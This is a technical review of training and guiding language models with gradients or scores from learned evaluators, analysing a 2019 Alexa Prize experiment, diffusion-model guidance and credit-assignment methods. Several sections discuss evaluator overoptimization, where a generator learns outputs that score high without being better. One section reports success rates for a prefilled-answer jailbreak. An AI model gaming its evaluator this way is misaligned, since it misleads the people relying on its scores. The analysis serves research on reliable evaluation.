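Only Gumbel-softmax improved all four language pairs, and three of its gains were statistically significant. Soft embeddings improved two pairs, and sparsemax slightly lowered BLEU on all four. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues suggest that sampling helped by exploring alternative words. However, the differences are small, and none of the methods improved English-to-Spanish translation much, where the original model was already strong.

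Training on soft embeddings generally lowered the entropy of the models' predictions on the German-to-English test set, which suggests that it did not mainly reward indecision. Entropy fell most with Gumbel-softmax but rose with sparsemax, perhaps because of the scale of the raw scores.

This is good evidence that soft embeddings do not always make a generator indecisive. But BERTScore discourages blended embeddings, because they usually match the reference translation less well than the right word does, and a conversation evaluator lacks this protection.

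The decline during longer training mentioned earlier occurred with Gumbel-softmax. Validation BLEU began to drop near step 1,200, even while BERTScore was improving. The inputs were nearly one-hot, so averaging is unlikely to have been the main cause. Making the evaluator's inputs more like real words therefore doesn't make it safe to train indefinitely.

### Results with diffusion language models

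Tejaswi and colleagues ran a more direct comparison using Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters that starts from a fully masked answer and fills it in step by step. At each step, they adjusted the raw word scores at the masked positions three times, using a reward model's gradient. They generated four answers to each prompt and scored the finished text, so a method could do well only if its gradients led to better real words.

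The table shows results at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by a 1-to-5 grade from LMUnit, a separate language-model judge that was not used in the guidance.

| Input to the reward model | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.38 / 4.15 | −0.84 / 3.91 | 2.98 / 4.02 |
| Soft embedding | 2.23 / 4.22 | 0.13 / 3.97 | 3.29 / 4.02 |
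| Straight-through | 1.80 / 4.22 | −0.63 / 3.93 | 2.66 / 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 2.20 / 4.25 | 0.02 / 3.98 | 3.41 / 4.04 |

Soft embeddings got higher rewards than straight-through on all three benchmarks, and also did so with a smaller and a larger reward model. With a second diffusion model, LLaDA, they got higher rewards in ten of twelve comparisons. Straight-through's approximation error therefore seems to have done more harm here than the unfamiliar inputs that soft embeddings produce. But the grades from the judge, LMUnit, differed by at most 0.04 between the two methods, so the extra reward made little difference to measured quality. EntRGi had the highest grade on each benchmark, also by small margins.

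At a sampling temperature of 0.1, the best of the four straight-through answers had a reward of 2.95 on RewardBench 2, against 2.19 with soft embeddings. The average over all four was slightly lower, at 1.47 against 1.62. Much of straight-through's advantage on the best answer probably comes from variety, because a low temperature makes the four answers very similar unless something varies them, as random hard tokens do. Variety may not be the whole explanation, since the judge also graded straight-through higher at this temperature.

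Diffusion models are a hard test for soft embeddings because they predict many positions at once. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "New York" or "Los Angeles". Its averaged embeddings at the two positions are the same as those of a model that also writes "New Angeles", so the reward model gets no information about which words belong together. Tejaswi and colleagues argue that the reward model needs realistic words at the uncertain positions to give a reliable gradient at the others. This may be why EntRGi often beat plain soft embeddings despite its weakness with ties.

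They also varied the number of gradient steps at each stage from one to five. Averaged over three reward models, going from four steps to five lowered the judge's grade from 4.12 to 4.03 on RM-Bench, left it at 3.96 on JudgeBench and raised it from 4.30 to 4.31 on RewardBench 2. These changes are much milder than their statement that the grade "collapses" beyond four steps. More steps also take longer, with three per stage producing half as many answers per second as one.

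The post-training method RGRL applies the same guidance to training. The diffusion model generates guided answers and then learns to make them more probable. The soft embeddings influence which answers the model learns from, but it trains only on the finished text. On prompts from real chatbot users, RGRL raised Dream's average reward by up to 0.90 more than a policy-gradient method did in the same number of training steps, and LLaDA's by up to 0.52 more. Guidance by EntRGi gave larger sustained gains than straight-through guidance. Again, the same reward model provided both the guidance and the scores.

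### How serious the gap is

Soft embeddings are clearly usable, since they produced helpful gradients for two diffusion models and for some language pairs. In the translation test, they also led the generator to concentrate its probability on fewer words. The gap between soft embeddings and real words causes errors that depend on the generator's uncertainty, the shape of the evaluator's scoring function and the amount of training.

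The evaluator's gradient is strongest at positions where several words are plausible, so it has the most influence there. Unfortunately, the soft embedding is also least like the embedding of any real word at those positions.

Fine-tuning also gives a model far more opportunity than guidance does to learn to produce blends that score too high. Guiding a diffusion model can take hundreds of gradient steps per answer, but the adjustments are temporary. In the tests above, the model committed to a real word after every three steps, then computed fresh probabilities for the remaining positions, and its parameters stayed the same. Fine-tuning a generator takes thousands of updates against the same evaluator, and their effects accumulate in the generator's parameters.

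The 2019 method is vulnerable to this gap for several reasons. Yi and colleagues averaged embeddings over the whole vocabulary, mention no lower temperature or other sharpening, and used a small frozen evaluator with a loss weight of 10. The cross-entropy term and the pretrained generator offer some protection. Their paper does not report the generator's entropy or its evaluator scores before and after fine-tuning, so the size of the gap in their system is unknown.

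A developer can check for the problem by scoring each reply twice, once as soft embeddings and once as the words the generator outputs. In the two-word example with an evaluator weight of 10, the soft-embedding score rises from 0.53 to 1.00 during training while the score for the output words stays at 0.37. If the scores diverge like this in a real system, low-temperature Gumbel-softmax is a reasonable first remedy, since it handled ties best and had the most consistent results in translation. The temperature seems to need careful tuning, because Zheng and colleagues observed a collapse when they raised it to 0.25.

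## Results of the 2019 Alexa Prize experiment

Adding the evaluator score to the training loss made the generator's replies only slightly better. Yi and colleagues got much larger gains from the simpler method of generating several replies and using the same evaluator to help choose one. Combining the two methods worked best.

### The four systems

The baseline is an encoder-decoder trained on cross-entropy alone. Its encoder and decoder are each a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network with one layer of 512 units. A GRU's learned gates control how much of its internal state carries over from one word to the next. The 4 million training pairs came from about 370,000 conversations, in which user utterances average only 3.6 tokens, so the generator often has little information to work with.

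The fine-tuned system is the same generator after further training on the combined loss, with an evaluator weight of 10.

The reranked system leaves the baseline generator unchanged. Beam search produces 15 candidate replies, the evaluator gives each one four "yes" probabilities, and a small network called the reranker combines them into one score. The chatbot returns the candidate with the highest score. The fourth system applies the same procedure to candidates from the fine-tuned generator.

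Yi and colleagues trained the reranker to predict BLEU, not human judgments. For each context, they computed the BLEU score of every candidate against the recorded reply and compared the candidates in pairs, of which 15 candidates give 105. The reranker learned to score the candidate with the higher BLEU above the other, using a max-margin loss:

loss = max(0, m − (r_high − r_low))

Here r_high and r_low are the reranker's scores for the candidates with higher and lower BLEU, and m is the target gap between the scores. With m = 1 and scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the loss is 0.5, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. Once trained, the reranker needs no recorded reply, because its only inputs are the evaluator's four probabilities.

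The reranker therefore does not necessarily favor replies with high evaluator scores. If candidates with a lower probability of being "comprehensible" had higher BLEU, it would learn to choose them. Fine-tuning, by contrast, always pushes up the sum of the four probabilities.

### Scores and ratings

The table gives three automatic measures and two human ratings. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-2 measure overlap with the recorded reply. ROUGE-2, which comes from summarisation research, counts shared word pairs. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs relative to the amount of text, so repetitive replies lower it. Four annotators scored 250 interactions from 1 to 5 for coherence and engagement.

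| System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-2 | Distinct-2 | Coherence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.9 | 5.1 | 0.011 | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| Reranked | 11.6 | 6.3 | 0.017 | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Fine-tuned on the combined loss | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.011 | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Fine-tuned and reranked | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.017 | 2.55 | 2.31 |

Fine-tuning alone raised coherence by 0.02 points and engagement by 0.07. It did not change Distinct-2, which measures the variety of word pairs and should rise when a generator gives fewer generic responses. The combined loss was introduced mainly to reduce generic responses, and these results show no clear sign that it did. Reranking raised Distinct-2 by about half without changing the generator, so the baseline could already produce more varied replies but ranked them below its first choice.

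All the ratings are low. Even the best system scored below 3, the midpoint of the scale, on both qualities.

Although the averages changed little, the fine-tuned generator's replies were quite different from the baseline's in both of the randomly selected conversations that Yi and colleagues print. In one, the chatbot had offered to talk about movies or music and the user answered "movies". The baseline replied "so do you". The fine-tuned generator replied "what actor love most", which is ungrammatical but on topic, and gives the user something to answer. When the other user asked for Fox News, the baseline wrote "I found" and the fine-tuned generator wrote "I heard of a man it may be interested in this news mentioned". If the evaluator had scored separate guesses under teacher forcing, one would expect strings of plausible words that do not form a sentence, but two examples are far too few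 to establish the cause.

### Could the gains be chance?

Yi and colleagues write in their introduction that "both of these methods significantly improve the system response quality". Their abstract also uses "significantly" when describing the system that combines the two methods. However, they report no significance test or confidence interval for the human ratings.

A rough calculation shows which differences are large enough to take seriously. Suppose that each system received ratings for 250 replies and that those ratings had a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two systems' averages would then have a 95% margin of error of about 0.18:

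1.96 × √(1/250 + 1/250) ≈ 0.18

The gains from fine-tuning alone (0.02 and 0.07) are well within that margin, as is the 0.08 that reranking added to coherence. The 0.36 that reranking added to engagement is twice the margin, and the combined system's gains over the baseline (0.21 and 0.51) are also outside it. The margin would be narrower if several annotators' ratings of each reply were averaged, and wider if the 250 interactions were divided among the four systems, but the paper does not make clear how the ratings were allocated. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42.

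A later Alexa Prize experiment shows how much data it takes to detect a small improvement. In *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023) compared a learned ranker with a rule-based one in 6,358 live conversations with Athena, a chatbot that chooses among replies from many separate generators. The average user rating rose from 3.64 to 3.77 with the learned ranker, a statistically significant gain (p < 0.01). With 250 ratings per system, a gain of that size could easily be chance.

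Harrison and colleagues also found that conversations lengthened from 15 turns to 25, but this comparison probably overstates the new ranker's effect. They counted only conversations in which it had chosen at least one reply, which is more likely in a long conversation. Still, their ratings came from people talking to the chatbot, whereas Yi and colleagues' annotators judged replies to other people's conversations.

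### Why reranking helped more

Yi and colleagues suspect that reranking gained more than fine-tuning because the reranker directly optimises BLEU. This is a good explanation for the BLEU scores, which reranking nearly doubled, but it does not explain why the annotators also found the reranked replies more engaging, since they were not rating similarity to the recorded reply.

The evaluator was probably more reliable in the reranked system than during fine-tuning. When reranking, it scored finished replies made of real words, like those in its training data, and developers can recompute features such as dialogue act and length for each candidate. During fine-tuning, it received averaged embeddings and features that stayed the same however the reply changed. The reranker also learned how much weight to give each of the four probabilities, while the combined loss just adds them.

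Part of the BLEU gain may come from length. BLEU's penalty factor for a reply shorter than the reference is

B = exp(1 − r/c)

where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the reply. The recorded replies average 23.2 tokens. If the generator's replies averaged 10 tokens, lengthening them to a little over 14 would double BLEU even if the words matched no better. Beam search tends to favour short replies, because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole, and reply length is one of the evaluator's features, so the reranker could have learned to pick longer candidates. In the two sample conversations, the reranked replies have ten words in total and the baseline's have five. But the fine-tuned replies are longer still, and fine-tuning hardly raised BLEU. Yi and colleagues do not report average lengths, which would show how much this matters.

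Overlap with the recorded replies is also a doubtful goal in this dataset, because many of those replies were scripted. The recorded answer to the request for Fox News, for example, begins "my developers are working hard to get you recent news". *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues) describes scripts and templates as standard ways for the competing chatbots to produce replies. A generator can therefore raise its BLEU score by reproducing stock phrases that have little to do with the conversation.

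### The Reddit test

Yi and colleagues repeated the reranking experiment on 9 million Reddit comments and their replies. They trained a larger generator, with three layers of 1,024 units, and a new reranker, but kept the evaluator trained on Alexa Prize conversations. BLEU-4 rose from 3.9 to 7.9, ROUGE-2 from 0.6 to 0.8 and Distinct-2 from 0.0047 to 0.0086. They concluded that the evaluator can also identify coherent and engaging replies in conversations between people.

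That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment included no human ratings of the Reddit replies, and the new reranker again learned to maximise BLEU. The test shows that the evaluator's four probabilities help predict overlap with a recorded reply on unfamiliar data, but they could do so by reflecting something as simple as length. BLEU roughly doubled on both datasets, although only one resembled the evaluator's training data. This gives reason to suspect that the gain depends on a general property of that kind rather than on a judgment of the conversation.

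Since they did not fine-tune the Reddit generator, the evidence for the combined loss comes from a single dataset and a single small generator.

### Combining the two methods

Fine-tuning seems to have helped more when a reranker chose the final reply. It raised coherence by 0.13 and engagement by 0.15 with reranking, compared with 0.02 and 0.07 without it. BLEU rose by about 5% in both cases.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning improved replies further down the list of 15 more than it improved the top one. A chatbot that always returns the top candidate would benefit little from this, but a reranker could pick the better replies. Rating candidates sampled from every position on both generators' lists would test this explanation. The extra gains are also within the rough margin of error, so they may be due to chance.

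### Missing measurements

The most useful missing number is the evaluator's own score before and after fine-tuning, because the published results are consistent with either a sharp rise or almost none. If the score rose sharply while the human ratings barely moved, the generator learned to produce responses that scored higher but that people didn't like much more, and the remedy would be a better evaluator or less training. If the score hardly rose, the gradient was too weak or the training too short, and a larger weight might have helped.

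The effect of the evaluator weight is also unknown, because Yi and colleagues report results only for a weight of 10. Ratings at several weights, such as 1, 10 and 100, would show whether quality was still rising at 10 or had already begun to fall.

The experiment also had no control group for the extra training. A generator trained further on cross-entropy alone, with the same small batches, might also have gained 0.3 points of BLEU. This is less likely because the baseline's development loss had converged, but it is still possible.

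The paper also does not describe any search for degenerate responses, such as a fixed sentence that scores well in every context. The unchanged Distinct-2 is some evidence against this, because a generator that had collapsed to a few sentences would produce far fewer distinct word pairs. It would not reveal subtler failures, such as ending every reply with a question.

### What became of the method

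Nobody seems to have published a replication of the combined loss. Amazon mostly used the evaluators in other ways. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, a 2018 report on the Alexa Prize, describes sharing them with the university teams and suggests building them into components such as dialogue managers, which decide what a chatbot does next.

The 2018 report also lists a fifth classifier, which predicts whether a reply is irrelevant or inappropriate. Its Matthews correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the best of the other four. The 2019 loss leaves it out, and the paper does not explain why. Subtracting its probability from the evaluator score would have given the generator a much more accurate signal about bad replies, though not about dull ones. For the correlations with human ratings, the 2018 report gives 0.25 for "on topic" and 0.4 for "interesting",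 while the 2019 paper gives the reverse, so one of them has probably switched the two.

For the third competition, in 2019 and 2020, Amazon again supplied conversation evaluators and also offered teams a neural response generator, first GPT and then GPT-2, fine-tuned on conversations between people. Gabriel and colleagues mention no evaluator term in the generator's training loss. They report mixed results with neural generators overall, and two teams, Athena and DREAM, found no benefit from them. Teams that relied on scripts and templates did not need a loss for training a generator.

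Later dialogue researchers have borrowed other parts of the work. Harrison and colleagues cite it as an example of response ranking. *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (2026) cites it on what engagement means, then prompts a small language model to rewrite its own replies to be more engaging. *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation* (2022) does train a generator against a learned classifier that predicts whether a reply contradicts the conversation so far. It uses policy gradient, so no gradient has to pass through the classifier.

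Later work outside chatbots also uses a scorer's gradient, with changes that address weaknesses of the 2019 design. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) uses the reward's gradient only to propose changes to individual tokens in a sampled text. It then computes the exact reward of the edited text and uses the accepted samples in a policy-gradient update, so it never rewards a blend of words. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) uses models that refine token embeddings over many steps and convert them to words only at the end. It trains a critic to estimate the value of the unfinished embeddings and keeps updating the critic as the generator changes, whereas Yi and colleagues froze their evaluator. The method improved results on four reasoning tasks.

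## Other ways to use the same evaluator

An evaluator can improve a chatbot without sending gradients to the generator. Reranking improved the chatbot this way in the 2019 experiment, and most current training against reward models also works without them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes policy gradient as the usual way to optimise a language model against a learned reward. Some recent methods combine the two approaches, using the evaluator's gradient to guide policy-gradient training or to revise a single reply.

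| Method | What the evaluator scores | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the evaluator | Soft embeddings, or hard tokens with a straight-through gradient | The generator's parameters | A backward pass through the evaluator, and a matching vocabulary |
| Reranking | Finished replies | Nothing | Several candidates for every reply, for as long as the chatbot is in use |
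| Policy gradient | Finished replies | The generator's parameters | Many sampled replies during training |
| Policy gradient guided by the evaluator's gradient | Finished replies | The generator's parameters | Sampled replies, plus a backward pass through the evaluator |
| Gradient-guided revision | Drafts of one reply | Only that reply | Extra drafts and backward passes for every reply |

### Reranking

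The simplest form of reranking, often called best-of-N, samples N replies and returns the one with the highest score. The evaluator can be a paid service that returns only a score, because the developer doesn't need access to its internals.

Reranking can only choose among the replies the generator proposes. If each candidate independently has a probability *q* of being good, the chance that at least one of N candidates is good is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With 15 candidates, this chance is 54% if one reply in 20 is good, but only 1.5% if one in 1,000 is.

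Beam-search candidates are often worse than this calculation suggests, because they are not independent. *A Brief Study on the Effects of Training Generative Dialogue Models* (Parthasarathi, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2021) lists five candidates from a travel chatbot trained on likelihood alone. All five are slight variations on "i can i do not have to help, sorry", so even a perfect evaluator could not have found a good reply among them.

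How much reranking helps depends on the models involved. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tests it on harmful requests in which the attacker also writes the first words of a compliant answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing the best of 64 replies reduced the attack's success rate from 54.0% to 34.3%. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, the rate fell only from 67.8% to 65.9%.

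More candidates can also make the result worse. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model rose and then fell as Lin and Zhang increased N to 48, even though the reward kept rising. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

### Policy gradient

Policy gradient changes the generator itself, using only the scores of finished replies. It aims to raise the expected score, which is the average of the evaluator score s(y) over every possible reply *y*, weighted by its probability:

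J = Σ_y p(y) s(y)

Only p(y) depends on the generator's parameters. Since the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y),

∇J = Σ_y p(y) s(y) ∇log p(y)

This is again an average over replies, so a developer can estimate it by sampling a reply, scoring it and computing s(y) ∇log p(y). The update makes the sampled reply more probable in proportion to its score. The formula doesn't use the evaluator's derivative. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

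For a single position, the derivative of log p_w with respect to the logit of word *v* is 1 − p_v if *v* is the sampled word *w*, and −p_v otherwise. Averaging the estimate over all possible samples gives the exact gradient:

∂J/∂f_v = p_v (s_v − s̄)

Here s_v is the evaluator score with word *v* in that position, and s̄ is the average score. A word's logit rises if its score is above average. In the earlier four-word example, "good" scores 0.881, "movie" 0.731, "the" 0.500 and "bad" 0.119, and the average is 0.660. The gradient for "good" is 0.5 × (0.881 − 0.660), or 0.110.

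Individual estimates vary widely around this figure. The estimate for the logit of "good" is 0.440 if the sampled word is "good" and −0.366 if it is "movie". The second estimate is negative because "movie" also scores well, and making it more probable takes probability from "good". The standard deviation of the estimates is 0.344, three times the gradient.

Subtracting a baseline *b* from the score reduces this noise. The estimate becomes (s(y) − b) ∇log p(y). Its average does not change, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so the average of ∇log p(y) is zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected reward as the best baseline. The expected reward is strictly the best only if ∇log p(y) has the same size for every sample, but it is usually a good choice. With a baseline of 0.660, sampling "movie" gives an estimate of only −0.035, and the standard deviation falls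 to 0.097.

The soft-embedding gradient for "good" was 0.128, which is 0.018 too high but has no sampling noise. Policy gradient needs about 360 samples without the baseline, or 29 with it, to reduce its typical error to 0.018.

Whole replies are much harder, because all the words share one score. Suppose that a reply has 23 such positions, about the average length in the Alexa Prize data, and that the evaluator adds up their scores. The random sampling of the other 22 words then adds noise to the estimate for each word. Matching the soft gradient's accuracy at one position takes about 1,470 sampled replies, even with the best baseline. In practice, the noise partly averages out across contexts, since they all share the generator's parameters.

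Parthasarathi and colleagues trained a dialogue generator on a policy-gradient counterpart of Yi and colleagues' combined loss. They added a REINFORCE term, weighted by 0.1, to the cross-entropy loss and used the average of the last 20 rewards as the baseline. The reward was the closeness between the average word embeddings of the sampled reply and the reference, rather than a learned evaluator's score.

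Volunteers compared the two generators' replies to 100 contexts from Frames, a small dataset of travel conversations. They found the new generator's replies more diverse or interesting in 65% of comparisons and the likelihood-only generator's in 16%, with ties in the rest. The new generator's lead on relevance was much smaller, at 45% to 38%, and agreement between the volunteers was only fair. The extra term brought no improvement on the larger MultiWOZ dataset. When Parthasarathi and colleagues forced the generator to try more unusual words there, some replies became incoherent, such as "okay pull d assisting joining botanic gardens, good and good bye".

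### Where the two gradients agree and where they part

The table compares the exact gradient with the soft-embedding gradient for the original four-word evaluator, sigmoid(2e₁ + e₂), and for one five times as steep, sigmoid(10e₁ + 5e₂).

| Word | Exact gradient | Soft-embedding gradient | Exact, steeper evaluator | Soft embedding, steeper evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.110 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.053 |
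| bad | −0.108 | −0.120 | −0.150 | −0.049 |
| movie | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.004 |
| the | −0.016 | −0.017 | −0.025 | −0.007 |

The exact gradient uses each word's real score. The soft gradient uses a linear estimate of that score, based on the evaluator's slope at the soft embedding. For the original evaluator, the estimates are 0.947 for "good" and 0.091 for "bad", fairly close to the real scores of 0.881 and 0.119. If the evaluator were linear, the estimates would equal the real scores and the two gradients would match.

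The steeper evaluator gives the soft embedding a score of 0.98, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so the slope there hardly reflects the scores of 0.50 for "the" and close to zero for "bad". The gradients all still have the right sign, but the one for "movie" is less than a tenth of its correct value. In the earlier two-word example, the soft gradient pushes the generator towards an even split even though the exact gradient is zero.

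The straight-through estimator has a similar weakness. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) proved that it is a first-order approximation of the exact gradient. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains that the exact gradient depends on differences in score between pairs of words, and that straight-through estimates each difference from the slope at the sampled word. In the four-word example, the estimator's average gradient for "good" is 0.083. Computing the real differences would require running the evaluator once for every word in the vocabulary, or 30,000 times for one position in Yi and colleagues' system.

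*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* also introduced ReinMax, which uses the average of the slopes at both words. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) notes that this is exact for any quadratic evaluator. In the two-word example, the opposite slopes at the two words cancel, and ReinMax gives the correct gradient of zero. But in the four-word example, its average for "good" is 0.075, slightly worse than straight-through's, because a sigmoid is flattest at the extremes. ReinMax's gradients are also noisier, with a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through, in a small generative model that Wang and Bui trained.

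REBAR, an older method that Wang and Bui also describe, gives an unbiased gradient estimate, as policy gradient does, and uses a Gumbel-softmax version of the sample to cancel part of the noise. If the scores for the soft version and the real sample match poorly, the estimate becomes noisier but stays unbiased.

*GRADE* compares backpropagation with policy gradients for training a language model. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a reward model trained on labelled reviews scored the results. Backpropagation with straight-through Gumbel-softmax reached an average test reward of 0.763, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Gradient variance was 0.003 with Gumbel-softmax and 0.050 with REINFORCE.

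However, the version that passed soft embeddings to the reward model had a gradient variance of 68.44 and a reward of only 0.590. This conflicts with the paper's proposition that Gumbel-softmax gradients vary no more than policy gradients. Backpropagating through a whole generated text can evidently be very unstable unless the reward model receives real words. Sentiment is also easy to judge from individual words, which favours any method that relies on the reward model's gradients.

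The high variance of REINFORCE may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that it is not a practical problem when fine-tuning a language model, because pretraining provides such a strong starting point. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that policy gradient also works with non-differentiable rewards, which backpropagation cannot use.

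### Using the gradient to divide credit among words

Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), the method mentioned earlier from Hu and colleagues, uses reward-model gradients to weight the words of a sampled reply.

It rests on a formal link between backpropagation and policy gradient. Suppose the reward model's score for a sampled reply is *s*, and its gradient at one word's embedding e_hard is ∇s. A linear approximation predicts that replacing this word with *v* would give the score

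ŝ_v = s + (E_v − e_hard) · ∇s

Subtracting the average prediction, weighted by the generator's probabilities, leaves (E_v − ē) · ∇s. The straight-through gradient for the logit of *v* is therefore

p_v (E_v − ē) · ∇s = p_v (ŝ_v − average of ŝ)

This has the same form as the exact policy gradient, p_v (s_v − s̄), but uses predicted scores instead of real ones. The difference between a score and the average is called an advantage. Hu and colleagues show that the straight-through gradient is a policy gradient whose advantages come from a linear approximation of the reward model. The algebra is exact, but the predicted scores are only as accurate as the approximation.

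DATC builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that samples several replies to the same prompt. GRPO gives every word in a reply the same advantage, A = (r − r̄)/σ, where *r* is the reply's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ measures the spread of the group's rewards. Training on a good reply therefore also makes any bad phrase in it more probable.

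To divide the credit, DATC uses the frozen reward model's gradient to calculate a value *d* for each word, which is the predicted change in reward from making that word more probable. The word's weight in a reply of T words is

w_t = T × exp(A d_t/τ) / Σ_u exp(A d_u/τ)

The weights average 1, and Hu and colleagues raise the temperature τ until every weight lies between 0.25 and 4. In the four-word example, *d* is 0.043 if the sampled word is "good" and −0.079 if it is "bad". "Good" would get a larger share of the reinforcement in a reply with a positive advantage, and "bad" would get a larger share of the suppression in a reply with a negative one. In one real training reply, DATC gave a very high weight to "accurately" where the model corrected "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece".

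Hu and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 prompts, with eight replies per prompt. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on two benchmarks. One of them, Arena-Hard, uses difficult prompts from real users. "Base" models had only light fine-tuning beforehand, while "Instruct" models are the developers' finished versions.

| Model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
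|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Base | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

The gains for Qwen3-14B Instruct are smaller than the standard deviation across DATC's three training runs, so they could be due to chance. The gains for the Base version are large, and a human evaluation confirmed them. Seven people compared four model versions' anonymous answers to 120 new prompts. DATC's answer won on 78 prompts, GRPO's won on 20, and answers from two other methods of dividing credit won on the remaining 22.

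The direction of the gradient is essential. When Hu and colleagues used only the sizes of the gradients, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 1.5%, below the model's 7.0% before reinforcement learning. P2T, a rival method, also uses reward-model gradients but scored 36.4%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Performance therefore also depends heavily on how a method converts the gradient into credit.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a language-model judge that outputs "True" or "False" for whether a reply meets a given criterion. If the verdict is "True", the method takes the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to each word's embedding and multiplies it by that embedding. A softmax over these products divides the reward among the words. Each word's advantage in GRPO then depends on the rewards from that word to the end of the reply.

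The judge was a frozen copy of the generator from before training, so no stronger model was needed. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the method raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.2 to 44.5, compared with 39.5 for ordinary GRPO, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 45.5 to 51.1, compared with 47.8. The method beat GRPO in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and test grader. In the training runs that Zhang and colleagues plot, GRPO took 1.7 to 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same level. The test graders were separate, larger models, so the gains do not just reflect the training judge's preferences.

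Direction mattered here too. Dividing the reward by the size of the gradient alone gave HealthBench scores of 38.0 and 38.7, no better than ordinary GRPO. (In the paper's comparison of these variants, the row for GRPO repeats the untrained model's scores, which makes them look better than they were.)

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding estimates the effect of replacing a word with a zero vector, which is an arbitrary comparison. In the four-word example, "the" has a zero embedding, so its product would be zero whatever its effect on the reply. DATC instead compares the word with the generator's other likely words, which is easier to justify. But Zhang and colleagues need gradients only for the words in the reply, not for the whole vocabulary. They could also train a Qwen model with a Llama judge.

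### Revising a reply while the chatbot writes it

Gradients can also improve a single reply without changing the generator. *∇-Reasoner* first drafts a complete answer, then applies the combined update described earlier to its logits over several steps. It picks the first word from the adjusted logits. If that word differs from the one in the draft, the model writes a new continuation and keeps the new word only if the reward is higher. It then moves on to the next word, skipping words the model is already confident about.

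With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, *∇-Reasoner* solved 80.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 77.8% for reranking eight answers and 71.2% for taking the model's single most probable answer. With the corresponding base model, the gain over reranking was only 0.8 percentage points, or four problems. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, a majority vote among eight answers did better than *∇-Reasoner* with both models.

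There is more direct evidence that the gradients help. When the language model proposed replacements without them, about 66% failed to raise the reward, as expected from chance. With gradients, 29% to 40% failed. The paper also reports up to 40.2% fewer model calls than sampling methods. However, it counts generating one word and processing an entire answer as one call each, so the reduction in computation or time may be much smaller.

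Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO (Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization), intervenes less often. When the entropy of the next-word probabilities exceeds a threshold, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient to choose one word to insert. The language model then continues until the next uncertain position. GGRO tries several such segments and keeps the one with the highest reward. At a typical threshold, it inserted about one word in ten.

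| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No intervention | Best of 64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests (lower is better) | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Helpfulness, graded by Gemini | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

Without the gradients, GGRO becomes reranking of short segments. In Lin and Zhang's test, removing the gradients raised the attack success rate from 26.0% to 38.0% but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 54.0% to 52.9%. The gradients therefore helped most where the model rarely proposed good replies. GGRO took 367 minutes on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64, but it was slower on short replies, taking 252 minutes against 201.

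### Choosing a method

Reranking is the best place to start because it takes little work and tests the evaluator before anyone trains against it. If people don't prefer the replies the evaluator scores highest among 15 real ones, a gradient from the same evaluator is unlikely to help. Success at reranking is weaker evidence than failure, because Malik and colleagues found that good rerankers can be poor training rewards. For a chatbot with many users, generating extra candidates for every reply may eventually take more compute than training.

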